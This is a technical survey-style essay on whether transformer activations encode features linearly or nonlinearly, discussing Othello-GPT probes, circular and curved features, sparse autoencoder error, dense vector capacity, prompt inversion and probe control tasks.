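For a while, the best-known evidence of a nonlinear code in a transformer came from a model trained on the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) found that only nonlinear probes could recover the state of the board from the model. Within a year, other researchers recovered it with linear probes trained to predict slightly different features.

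### The Othello board

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the mover's own, and every trapped disc changes colour.

Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT, with eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It learned to predict a legal next move from the list of squares played so far, and was never given the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It can't have done this by memorising games, because a copy trained without one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02% on games it had never seen.

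Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than their 27% to 29% error on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer of ReLUs were wrong on only 1.7% of squares after the seventh layer. Their error on the untrained network was 26%, so they weren't simply computing the board from traces of the move list. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

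They also showed that the model uses the board state. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's prediction changed for one square, then ran the rest of the model. For an altered board with N legal moves, they took the model's top N predictions and counted the legal moves missing from them plus the illegal moves among them. The average was 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the edit. For boards that no legal game could produce, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

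### Relabelling the discs

The best linear probe could have been detecting which squares were occupied and almost nothing about the colour of the discs. On average, about 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong on half of the other 47%, or about 23.5% of squares. The best linear probe did only slightly better, with an error rate of 20.4%.

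One possible explanation, consistent with the linear representation hypothesis, is that the model stores the discs linearly but under a different description. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested one such description on the same trained model. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the current player and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The current player changes with every move, so an unflipped black disc alternates between the two labels.

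| Probe | Lowest accuracy at any layer | Highest accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

With the new labels, the linear probe was more accurate than the nonlinear probe had been with the old ones.

The old labels, black and white, needed a nonlinear probe because they depend on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, in a way no linear readout can capture. Let p be +1 for a disc that is mine (the current player's) and −1 for one that is yours, and let s be +1 when black is the current player and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when p and s are equal. Suppose a linear readout ap + bs + c is positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. In the two black cases, a + b + c and −a − b + c are both positive, so their sum,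 2c, is positive. In the two white cases, a − b + c and −a + b + c are both negative, so their sum, also 2c, is negative. This is a contradiction, so no linear readout of p and s can separate black discs from white ones. A probe with a hidden layer can combine p and s, which is why the board looked nonlinear.

The new labels also suit the task better. When discs are labelled relative to the player, the same rule determines which moves are legal for black and for white, so one set of weights can serve both colours. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that fit this account. These heads attend only to every second move, and so only to one player's moves.

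The linear directions also made the model easier to edit. Li and colleagues had needed several steps of gradient descent, but Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for one square at each layer.

| Edit | Average errors with no edit | With the nonlinear probe | By adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

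The nonlinear edits had worked nearly as well for changing colours. Their success therefore showed that the model uses the board state, but not that it encodes that state nonlinearly.

This was a real test of the linear representation hypothesis, since the relabelled probe could easily have failed. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for each square whose disc the latest move had flipped. A linear probe detected these squares with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of up to 97%. Subtracting the direction reduced the average number of errors on the altered board from 1.69 to 0.49, so the model uses this feature as well, though the edit was less precise than the others.

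Later work repeated parts of the result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same linear board representation in another Othello model trained from scratch. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and matched their internal representations to board positions with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. The board representation is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one small model, though this matching doesn't test whether it is linear in all seven.

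### Circles for days and months

Some features cannot be described naturally with a single direction. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another. They used existing SAEs for GPT-2 small and their own for Mistral 7B, grouped similar learned directions, and plotted the part of the activations that each group accounted for. In one plot, the days formed a ring in calendar order.

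They then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When they replaced the circular part of the activation vector with the part for a different starting day, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changed their answers to match. A circle suits this task because moving forward by one day is always the same rotation of 360/7, or about 51 degrees, even from Sunday to Monday. On a straight line, those two days would be at opposite ends.

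A circle isn't nonlinear compression, though the reason depends slightly on what we count as the features. If the feature is the position in the week, the activations store one number in two dimensions, as its sine and cosine. This code is nonlinear in that number, but it uses more dimensions than the number needs, whereas the two-into-one packing code puts two numbers in one dimension.

If each day is a separate feature, the circle does save space, but by ordinary superposition. The representation is a sum of features along seven fixed directions in a plane, much like the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues' toy network learned for five features. When Monday is active at strength 1, its readout is 1, the readouts for Tuesday and Sunday are 0.62, and those for the other days are negative. A threshold of 0.8 therefore identifies the day without error. This works because a model rarely has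 to represent two days at the same position in the text. If Monday and Wednesday were both active, their sum would point towards Tuesday, giving it a readout of 1.25, while the readouts for Monday and Wednesday would be only 0.78, below the threshold.

### A curve for counting characters

Gurnee and colleagues (2025) described a more elaborate case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict the next token in text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict when the line will end. That requires the number of characters in the line so far, the line width and the length of the next word, none of which appears directly in the tokens.

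To find how the model represents the character count, the researchers averaged its activation vectors over many positions with the same count. As the count rises, the average moves along a winding curve that lies mostly within about six dimensions. Each SAE feature is active over one stretch of the curve, corresponding to a range of counts, and the stretches overlap.

The model also has a curve for the line width. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that their dot product is largest when the line is nearly full. Later, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word along roughly perpendicular directions, so a linear function of the two determines whether the word fits. Editing the representation of the character count changed where the model predicted line breaks, so the model uses this representation too.

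A straight line would store the count in one dimension instead of six, but a dot product with points on that line could only rise or fall steadily as the count increases. No single neuron could respond to counts near 40 but not to counts near 20 or 60. On a curve that keeps turning into new dimensions, a dot product can peak at 40 and be small elsewhere, so later layers can pick out a narrow range of counts in one step. Using extra dimensions this way resembles the codes from communications engineering mentioned earlier that map a signal to a long curve to protect it from noise, not the ones that fit two signals into one.

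The survey by Lee and colleagues lists more curved features. Three language models represent the numbers in two-digit addition as a spiral, and Llama 3 70B represents the periodic table in a similar way. The number spiral is another case of one quantity spread over several dimensions.

### How far renaming can go

The Othello result supported the linear representation hypothesis, but it also shows how a defender could dismiss any evidence against it, by saying whenever a feature looks nonlinear that it was the wrong feature. Nanda and colleagues discuss this problem and write that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". They imagine finding a neuron that stores the square of a distance, which may be a more natural feature than the distance itself because Newton's law of gravity uses the square.

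With no limit on the choice of features, a defender of linear directions can always find a description that fits, but some descriptions require far more features than others. Suppose a network packs ten independent features, each with 100 distinguishable values, into a few dimensions by a nonlinear formula. Describing the code with one feature for each combination of values would take 100¹⁰ features instead of ten. In the Othello case, the description had three labels per square both before and after the change. Besides making the linear probe work, the new labels led to simpler and more precise edits, and they fit the alternating attention heads, which the old labels did not explain.

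So a renaming should count in favour of linearity if it adds few features and makes predictions that hold elsewhere in the network. Replacing one position on a circle with a sine and a cosine passes this test reasonably well. The character count is harder to judge. Six coordinates describe it compactly but don't have obvious meanings. The SAE's features have clear meanings because each covers a range of counts, but the ranges overlap and it takes many features to describe one number.

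### The case against the strong hypothesis

Renaming is a particular problem for the strong form of the hypothesis. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. Finding many linear features doesn't show that nearly all features are linear, especially if researchers mostly use methods that can find only linear ones.

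Smith also questions whether a longer list of SAE directions necessarily describes a model better. A model might represent coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. A large SAE might instead learn nine directions, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Both lists reconstruct the activations exactly, but the list of nine doesn't show that the model represents colour and shape separately.

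His most far-reaching argument is that a model may have knowledge that it doesn't represent as a feature. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation, which is knowledge that exists only in how a system behaves. For example, a collection of circuits in a chess program could produce the right knight moves even if none of them stores the rule for how knights move as a variable in the program's activations.

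Othello-GPT may use more than one circuit to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues expected the model to work out the board first and the legal moves afterwards. But from about the middle of the game, the legal moves often became readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often towards the end, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler circuits handle some endgame positions, perhaps by combining "empty" with features such as being surrounded by the current player's discs. Editing the board state in the second half of the game still changed the predictions, reducing the average errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model still used the board circuit alongside any shortcuts.

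Tacit knowledge is in a network's weights, while nonlinear compression concerns how the network stores information in its activations. Tacit knowledge would therefore be evidence against the claim that a full list of linear features explains a model, but not evidence of nonlinear compression.

### A version of the hypothesis that can fail

Lee and colleagues argue that, as researchers usually state it, the linear representation hypothesis isn't a scientific hypothesis, because supporters of the weak form can dismiss any nonlinear feature as not one of those they meant. Their remedy is to make a separate claim for each case. A claim must name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the set of inputs, along with a measure of error and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix W and some constant vector b satisfy

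average error of (Wh + b) as a prediction of the feature ≤ ε

where h is the activation vector. This is a condition on linear accessibility, not on linear representation.

With a tolerance of 5% wrong squares, the claim that Othello-GPT linearly represents each square as black, white or empty fails at every layer. The claim that it linearly represents each square as mine, yours or empty holds from the third measured layer onwards. These claims concern different features, so the second can be true without making the first true.

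The survey counts the circular days as a counterexample to the strong hypothesis. Under its own definition, the verdict depends on how we specify the feature:

| What the readout must predict | Result for seven days evenly spaced on a circle |
|---|---|
| Which of the seven days it is (highest of seven scores) | Always correct |
| The sine and cosine of the position in the week | Exact |
| The day's number, from 1 to 7 | Explains about 66% of the variance |

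The definition requires researchers to choose one of these specifications before testing, so they can't rename the feature if the test fails. It doesn't determine which specification is right.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish forming a representation from using it. A successful linear probe shows only that the information is available. To show that the model uses it, a researcher has to change the representation and observe the corresponding change in the output. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports that a linear probe can read the board even in a single-layer model, but this alone doesn't show that the model uses the board to predict moves. The edits to the eight-layer Othello-GPT provided that evidence for the larger model.

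Lee and colleagues sorted previous results by layer in their survey and found a mismatch with theory. The softmax arguments described earlier predict linear structure at the final layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear features and the most effective edits in middle layers. Several of the reported nonlinear features come from the final layer. Lee and colleagues consider the mismatch an open problem.

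### Atomic features as a possible reply

Peng and colleagues respond to the renaming problem by assuming that a linear description of a model exists and proving that, under certain conditions, no equally economical alternative does. If they are right, the features don't depend on the observer's choice of description.

Their theory assumes that the model has an exact linear representation with M directions, called atoms. Atom strengths are never negative, and at most K atoms are active on any input. The theory also assumes that no combination of 2K or fewer atoms, with strengths of either sign, can nearly cancel out. This separation condition guarantees that two different sparse lists of strengths always produce clearly different activation vectors.

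The uniqueness theorem adds one assumption, that the inputs are rich. For every set of K atoms, there must be inputs that use those atoms with strengths varied enough that no simple linear rule, or finite list of such rules, links them. Any competing set of directions that also describes every activation vector exactly, and meets the same separation condition, then has two limits:

- It can't manage with fewer than K active directions per input.
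- If it has fewer than M directions in total, some inputs must need at least 2K of them.

A set with the same total number of directions and the same maximum per input must consist of the original atoms. The proof links each atom to the competing directions that reconstruct it. If every input uses fewer than 2K competing directions, each of the M atoms can be paired with a different one, so there must be at least M competing directions.

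Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk could invent the word "sidewalktree". To mention a tree standing alone, they would then need two words, such as "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", where "tree" would do. The more varied the scenes they have to describe, the less useful such invented words are.

The separation condition rules out the easiest way to relabel nonlinear compression as linear. As shown earlier, the packing code becomes linear if its features are y and q, where q is x rounded, because t = q + y/3. But raising q by 1/3 and lowering y by 1 leaves t unchanged, so the two directions cancel, which the condition forbids. The onion code's nearly parallel directions would also violate the condition. If a layer used either code, the postulate would be false for that layer, even if the features were relabelled as q and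 y.

The reply's main weakness is the richness assumption. In Smith's example, an object is never both red and blue, and if colours and shapes are only present or absent, their strengths don't vary. The inputs aren't rich, so the theorem doesn't determine whether the six directions or the nine are the true ones. With nine, each object needs one active direction instead of two.

Curved features raise the same difficulty. Peng and colleagues suggest that these features are consistent with the theory, since atoms whose strengths rise and fall together can trace out a curve even if their directions are unrelated. For example, winter, spring, summer and autumn could have four perpendicular directions, with each strength following a smooth wave between 0 and 1 over the year and peaking in its own season. The activation vector would then move around an exact circle as the date changes. They found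 that small sets of SAE features recover the curved arrangements of dates and of colours in real embeddings. But in the four-season example, the strengths of winter and summer always add up to 1, as do those of spring and autumn. Because the strengths follow this fixed linear rule, the theorem can't show that the four seasons are the atoms.

#### Testing the theory

The atoms aren't directly observable, so Peng and colleagues derived predictions about SAEs. According to their recovery principle, an SAE too small to hold every atom should still learn the most common ones if it allows about the right number of active features per input. They tested three consequences by training SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 directions on the outputs of two text-embedding models, one from the Gemini family and one based on Llama.

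| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger SAEs keep many of the features that smaller ones find | About 70% of directions in SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in every larger SAE |
| SAEs trained on different texts share features | 26% to 59% of directions matched, against at most 15% for principal components |
| Large SAEs recover both broad features and their narrower subtypes | Average recovery at every level was best at the two largest sizes |

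Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

The third result goes against a common worry that broad SAE features split into ever narrower ones as the SAE grows. A feature for words beginning with "a", for instance, became harder to find in medium-sized SAEs, which had separate features for "ab", "ap" and so on, but reappeared in the largest one. This drop at middle sizes disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use more active features per input, so the splitting may have been mostly a result of allowing too few.

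These results are good evidence that SAE features are more stable than many researchers believed. They are weaker evidence for the full theory, partly because its guarantees are loose. For example, if the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number of shared features that the recovery principle guarantees grows only with the square root of the SAE's size. For an SAE of size 4,096, that is about 64 features, up to an unknown constant. The experiment found nearly 3,000, but a much lower match rate would also have been consistent with the theory.

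The tests also don't rule out some nonlinear compression. If a model stored most features linearly and packed a few others, SAEs of different sizes could still agree on the linear ones. The packed ones might be among the 30% or so of directions without a consistent match, or in the part of the activations that the SAEs failed to reconstruct. The choice of models also matters, because other programs compare a text-embedding model's final outputs by dot products, which gives training a direct reason to make those outputs linear. Packing would be more useful in the middle of a language model, where one layer stores information for a much later one. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next place to test the theory.

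## How much information language-model activations hold beyond linear readouts

Researchers can look for information that SAEs miss without knowing what it is about. They can start by measuring how much information a single vector can hold.

### Long texts stored in one input vector

A language model normally receives one vector per token. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tried to encode a whole text in one vector. They froze the model's weights and put a trainable vector at the start of the input. They then adjusted the vector by gradient descent, for up to 5,000 steps, so that the model would predict each token of a chosen text from the vector and the preceding tokens. They counted a text length as a success if the model predicted 99% of the tokens correctly.

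| Model | Dimensions | Longest book text | Longest random word list | Information gain on books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 tokens | 65 tokens | 396 bits |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 tokens | 139 tokens | 793 bits |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 tokens | 316 tokens | 2,120 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 tokens | 792 tokens | 4,866 bits |

The token counts overstate how much the vector holds, because the model can guess many of a book's tokens without the vector. Information gain corrects for this by measuring how much the vector reduces the model's total uncertainty about the text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was 4,541 bits on random words, nearly the same as on books, although the random texts were half as long.

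The largest gain is about 1.2 bits per dimension. The vector has 4,096 dimensions of 16 bits each, so the text accounts for about 7% of the available bits. This amount is still six times the 780 bits needed to specify which 50 of a million features are active.

A vector can meet the 99% criterion and still fail to reproduce its text, because one early mistake can throw off everything the model generates afterwards. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that vectors for 1,568 tokens gave 99.96% accuracy when Llama-3.1-8B always received the correct preceding tokens, but only 40% when it had to continue from its own output. They then extended each text one token at a time, adding the next token only after the model had reproduced the text so far perfectly. This stricter method still reached 1,438 tokens on average, and 1,697 when they confined the search to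 fewer dimensions.

Decoding these vectors takes more than dot products. Kuratov and colleagues found many different vectors that reproduced the same 64-token text, and in every case they examined, some points on the straight line between two of them gave errors. This couldn't happen if the model chose each token by comparing dot products with the vector, because a token that has the highest dot product at both ends of a line also has the highest everywhere in between.

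The decoder also needs depth. Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first one, two or four layers and briefly retrained each version, after which the versions could store 97, 184 and 400 tokens respectively. They describe capacity as rising steadily with depth, but in SmolLM2-1.7B the first eight layers stored 455 tokens and the full model stored only 335.

Some of the decoding could come from feedback, as in the onion code, because the model sees the text so far at every step. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed this feedback by having the model produce the whole text in a single pass from one copy of a first optimised vector followed by many copies of a second. Llama-3.1-8B still produced 724 tokens of book text, so the layers can unpack a dense vector without feedback. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B failed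 even on two-token texts when given only one vector, repeated at every position. For natural text, the single pass most often recovered about half as much information as decoding with feedback.

These results measure what a model can decode. They don't show that a model produces such dense vectors itself, because an outside optimiser built each one using the known answer, and no layer of the model had to compute it.

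The optimised vectors also behave unlike ordinary activations. Tarasov and colleagues put one before the full text it encoded and tested Llama-3.1-8B on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Accuracy fell from 62% to 41% (guessing gives 25%). On MMLU, a test of general knowledge in which the model had to write its answer, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector in the same place did little harm. Blocking attention to the optimised vector in the first several layers restored the HellaSwag score but ruined the reproduction of the text. The vector seems to work by taking over early computations that the model needs for other purposes. *Memory Tokens* (2025), which reports similar vectors, leaves open how a model could use them for anything except reproducing the text.

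### Recovering the prompt from hidden states

Activations that a model computes itself also preserve a great deal of information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never give a transformer the same final activation vector at the last token. For any pair of different prompts, the weights that make the two vectors equal fill zero volume in the space of all possible weights. Randomly initialized weights fall outside that set with probability one, and this remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps. In billions of comparisons across six language models, no two prompts gave the same vector.

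The theorem assumes smooth activation functions and exact real numbers. Two vectors that differ only in the twentieth decimal place count as different, so the theorem guarantees no minimum distance between them, and a single number of unlimited precision could also represent every prompt distinctly. Nikolaou and colleagues measured distances in GPT-2 and Gemma-3 models that were far above their collision threshold of 10⁻⁶. This is more reassuring, but it doesn't show that a later layer could use those differences to distinguish the prompts.

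Their algorithm for recovering a prompt uses the vectors at every position. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector. It then uses the known first token to find the second in the same way, and so on. Each vector therefore only needs to identify one token. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so identifying one takes at most 16 bits, and each vector contains 768 numbers.

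*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) tested a slower variant on GPT-2's last layer. It recovered 67% of ten-token web prompts exactly, and 97.5% with twice as many search steps and 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovered all 100 prompts used to compare the two methods. Both methods need the model's weights because they rerun the model on each guess. A correct guess reproduced the stored vector with a squared error of around 10⁻¹¹, which only an exact rerun of the same computation can give.

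Information can be present in this sense, and even reach the model's output, without the model using it. Nazir (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, trained a separate model to reconstruct hidden prompts from the next-token probabilities over several steps of generation, and in one case raised exact recovery from 17% to 60%. The original model doesn't need to reconstruct its prompt from those probabilities. Showing that a model uses information requires an intervention, as in the Othello experiments.

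### What sparse autoencoders leave out

The part of an activation vector that an SAE fails to reconstruct may also hold information that linear readouts miss. Its size depends on the model, the layer and the SAE. For example, an SAE with 50,000 directions, trained on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, left 13.6% of the variance unexplained (Claflin, 2026, *Feature Integration Spaces*).

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this error in 329 SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from the activation vector to the SAE's error vector on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. Depending on the SAE, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance. This linearly predictable part shrank as the SAEs grew, so it probably includes many features that the SAEs hadn't learned yet. In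 middle layers, the remaining "nonlinear error" stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, as long as the number of active directions per input did too.

A perfectly linear code can produce nonlinear error in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so nonlinear error does not by itself show that a layer stores features nonlinearly. Suppose a layer stores one feature along one direction, and the SAE sets strengths below 0.3 to zero and reproduces the rest exactly. Because of this threshold, the error equals the feature's strength below 0.3 and is zero otherwise, which is not a linear function of the activation.

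Engels and colleagues tested one version of this explanation. They kept each SAE's directions but replaced its encoder with a search for a better combination of them. Total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear error barely changed. The encoder's poor combinations therefore can't account for most of the nonlinear error, though the directions themselves could still be wrong.

Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B SAE. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable on an automated test. This suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered linear features, but the differences are small. Other researchers had earlier proposed that activations contain a dense component,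 something like random noise, that no sparse list of directions can capture. If so, that component still affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the SAE's output, the predictions recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size.

One of their measurements favours linear features overall. If a vector is a sum of features along nearly perpendicular directions, its squared length is close to the sum of the squared feature strengths. If each feature is also either absent or present at a fixed strength, its squared strength is a multiple of its strength, so a linear probe should be able to predict the vector's squared length. The probe did so almost perfectly for full activation vectors, and clearly less well for the nonlinear error. But a few very strong directions could produce the same result for the full vectors, so this is weak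 evidence about the many fainter features.

Nonlinear compression need not increase an SAE's reconstruction error. If a layer stores t from the Z = 3 code along some direction, an SAE can learn that direction as a feature and use t as the feature's activation. The reconstruction is then perfect, although the SAE has one feature where the network has two. A researcher inspecting that feature would see it get stronger as x rises, with large unexplained variations caused by y. SAE error therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much nonlinear compression a network uses.

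#### The dual-encoding proposal

Claflin proposes a more specific explanation for the missing part, which is that activations encode both which features are present and how they combine. For example, "surprise" with "birthday" suggests joy, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety. An SAE that lists features separately would miss this difference.

To test this, Claflin trained a second model to predict the SAE's error from its feature values. One component was linear, and the other multiplied pairs of features. Together they reduced the error by 23.4%, with the linear component supplying 95.5% of the correction by size. A linear correction adds a fixed vector for each feature, in proportion to its strength, so it only changes that feature's direction. By this measure, nearly all of the improvement is compatible with an ordinary linear code.

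When Claflin trained all the components together, the error fell by 41.3% compared with an SAE alone. Claflin emphasises that the nonlinear component achieved 16.5% of the total improvement with 3% of the parameters, but that figure comes from testing the component on its own. Replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction disturbs the model's predictions. The linear component alone reduced this disturbance by 50.9%, and the nonlinear one alone by 8.6%. Together they reduced it by 51.9%, so adding the nonlinear component to the linear one gained only one percentage point.

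The size of the linear gain may partly reflect a poorly trained baseline. Claflin used 5 million tokens of text, whereas Engels and colleagues trained their SAEs on error vectors for about 100 million tokens. Claflin's study also covers only one layer of one model.

Claflin also found that changing one of the learned combination features affected formal and emotional vocabulary non-additively (p = 0.027). But the layers after the intervention are nonlinear, so even a change to a linear code could have non-additive effects on the output. Storing a product of features along its own direction also wouldn't be compression.

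### Linear and nonlinear probes on the same activations

Training linear and nonlinear probes on the same activations seems to be the most direct way to find what linear readouts miss. For the small codes described earlier, we can calculate how much of a feature's variance the best possible probe of each kind would explain. The table shows the results.

| What the layer holds | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
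|---|---|---|
| Two features on perpendicular directions | 100% | 100% |
| z₁ − z₂ in one dimension, each active 5% of the time | 50% | About 95% |
| Feature x in the Z = 3 code | 79% | 89% |
| Feature y in the Z = 3 code | 11% | 100% |

The second row is a linear code and still shows a large gap, so a gap alone can't identify nonlinear compression. In Othello-GPT, such a gap vanished once the researchers changed the labels. The absence of a gap doesn't rule out nonlinear compression either, since linear and standard nonlinear probes both failed on the onion code.

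Giving the probe extra information would separate the two codes better. If a linear probe for z₁ also receives the true value of z₂, it can add z₂ back and recover z₁ exactly. Giving a linear probe for y the true value of x helps much less, raising its score only from 11% to 53%, because the probe needs the rounded version of x to undo the packing. With the rounded value instead, it reaches 100%. A modest gain from x and a perfect score from rounded x would together be quite specific evidence of a staircase in the code.

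In a language model, it would be hard to know which features to pair. A list of 1,000 candidates has about 500,000 pairs, and the segment boundaries are also unknown. Interference from many other features would lower all the scores. The test is more practical when a researcher already suspects that two particular features share a direction.

### Rounding activations

Quantisation rounds a network's numbers to a small set of levels to save memory and computing time. Rounding activations to 8 bits, or 256 levels, usually reduces a language model's accuracy only slightly. Rounding to 4 bits, or 16 levels, is harder and tends to need special treatment of unusually large values. If a model works almost as well after rounding, it can't depend heavily on information stored in finer differences.

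The Z = 3 code doesn't need very fine differences, though. The table gives its total squared error in x and y when we divide the range of t into equal steps and round each value to the middle of its step. In the last column, y occupies only the middle 80% of each segment, leaving the gaps that Floor and colleagues recommended.

| Levels for t | Store x only | Z = 3 code | Z = 3 code with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
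| Unlimited | 0.083 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 256 (8 bits) | 0.083 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| 16 (4 bits) | 0.084 | 0.053 | 0.014 |
| 8 (3 bits) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 0.048 |

At 4 bits, the plain code loses much of its advantage, mainly because rounding moves about 4% of inputs across a segment boundary. The gaps prevent almost all of these crossings, because the largest rounding error is 1/32 (about 0.031) and every value of t is at least 0.033 from any boundary. Each segment then has about five levels left for y, enough to distinguish low, medium and high values.

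These figures assume that t has a coordinate to itself and fills the whole rounding range. In a real layer, a feature is usually spread over many coordinates. Suppose a layer has 4,096 coordinates of typical size σ, each rounded to 16 levels (4 bits) between −4σ and 4σ. The steps are σ/2 wide, so the typical rounding error is 0.14σ. A dot product with any direction of length 1 has an error of about the same size, because the errors in separate coordinates partly cancel. The whole vector has length 64σ. If it consists of 50 equally strong, nearly perpendicular features, each contributes about 9σ, so the rounding noise is about 1.6% of a feature's full strength. With 200 active features, the noise is 3.2%, close to the 3.6% at which the plain Z = 3 code stops being worthwhile. With 8-bit rounding, it is 0.1% to 0.2%.

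Larger values of Z would do much worse because decoding y multiplies the noise by Z. At Z = 20, even the 1.6% noise would shift y by about a third of its range, so almost all information about y would be lost. Tolerance of 4-bit rounding is therefore good evidence against codes with dozens of segments, but little evidence about codes with two or three. It also doesn't rule out other kinds of dense code, since 4,096 numbers with 4 bits each still hold 16,384 bits, over three times what Kuratov and colleagues stored in one vector.

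Two practical details limit what such a test can show. Common methods round the copies of activations that enter matrix multiplications but keep the running sum in the residual stream at higher precision. The test still applies to packed values, because attention heads and neurons read the stream through those rounded copies, so a packed value would have to survive rounding each time a layer used it. The bigger problem is that researchers usually report an average over all tokens. If a packed feature matters for one token in 1,000, and losing it raises the loss on that token by 1, the average rises by only 0.001.

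Rounding along one suspected direction would avoid this dilution. If that direction carries the Z = 3 code, replacing t with the middle of its segment should remove y and keep the coarse value of x. The model should then make mistakes only where it needs y, which a researcher could test.

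## What a successful nonlinear decoder proves

In both Othello-GPT and the small recurrent networks, nonlinear probes succeeded where linear ones failed. In Othello-GPT, the linear probes failed only because the researchers had chosen labels that didn't suit the model, and nobody could tell this from the nonlinear probes' high accuracy.

Researchers who doubt that all features are linear may still use only linear methods, because a linear probe can compute little on its own. When it succeeds, the network has probably done most of the computation. A more flexible probe may compute the feature itself. Different prompts almost always give different activation vectors, so a powerful enough probe could in principle identify the prompt and calculate any property of it, even one that the network never uses. The same concern applies to decoders that describe activations in words.

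### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same in every sentence, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

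| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorising, so the gain is poor evidence of nonlinear structure in ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of the memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy. This is encouraging for the search for nonlinear codes, because the decoder for the Z = 3 packing code needs only four ReLUs and would fit in a probe that small.

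Selectivity also depends on the representation. The same linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompting-based probe reached about 74% on random tags. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests had suggested the opposite, so the paper questions whether success on random labels comes only from the probe.

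Researchers can design a control to test whether a probe relies on a shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Early states work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

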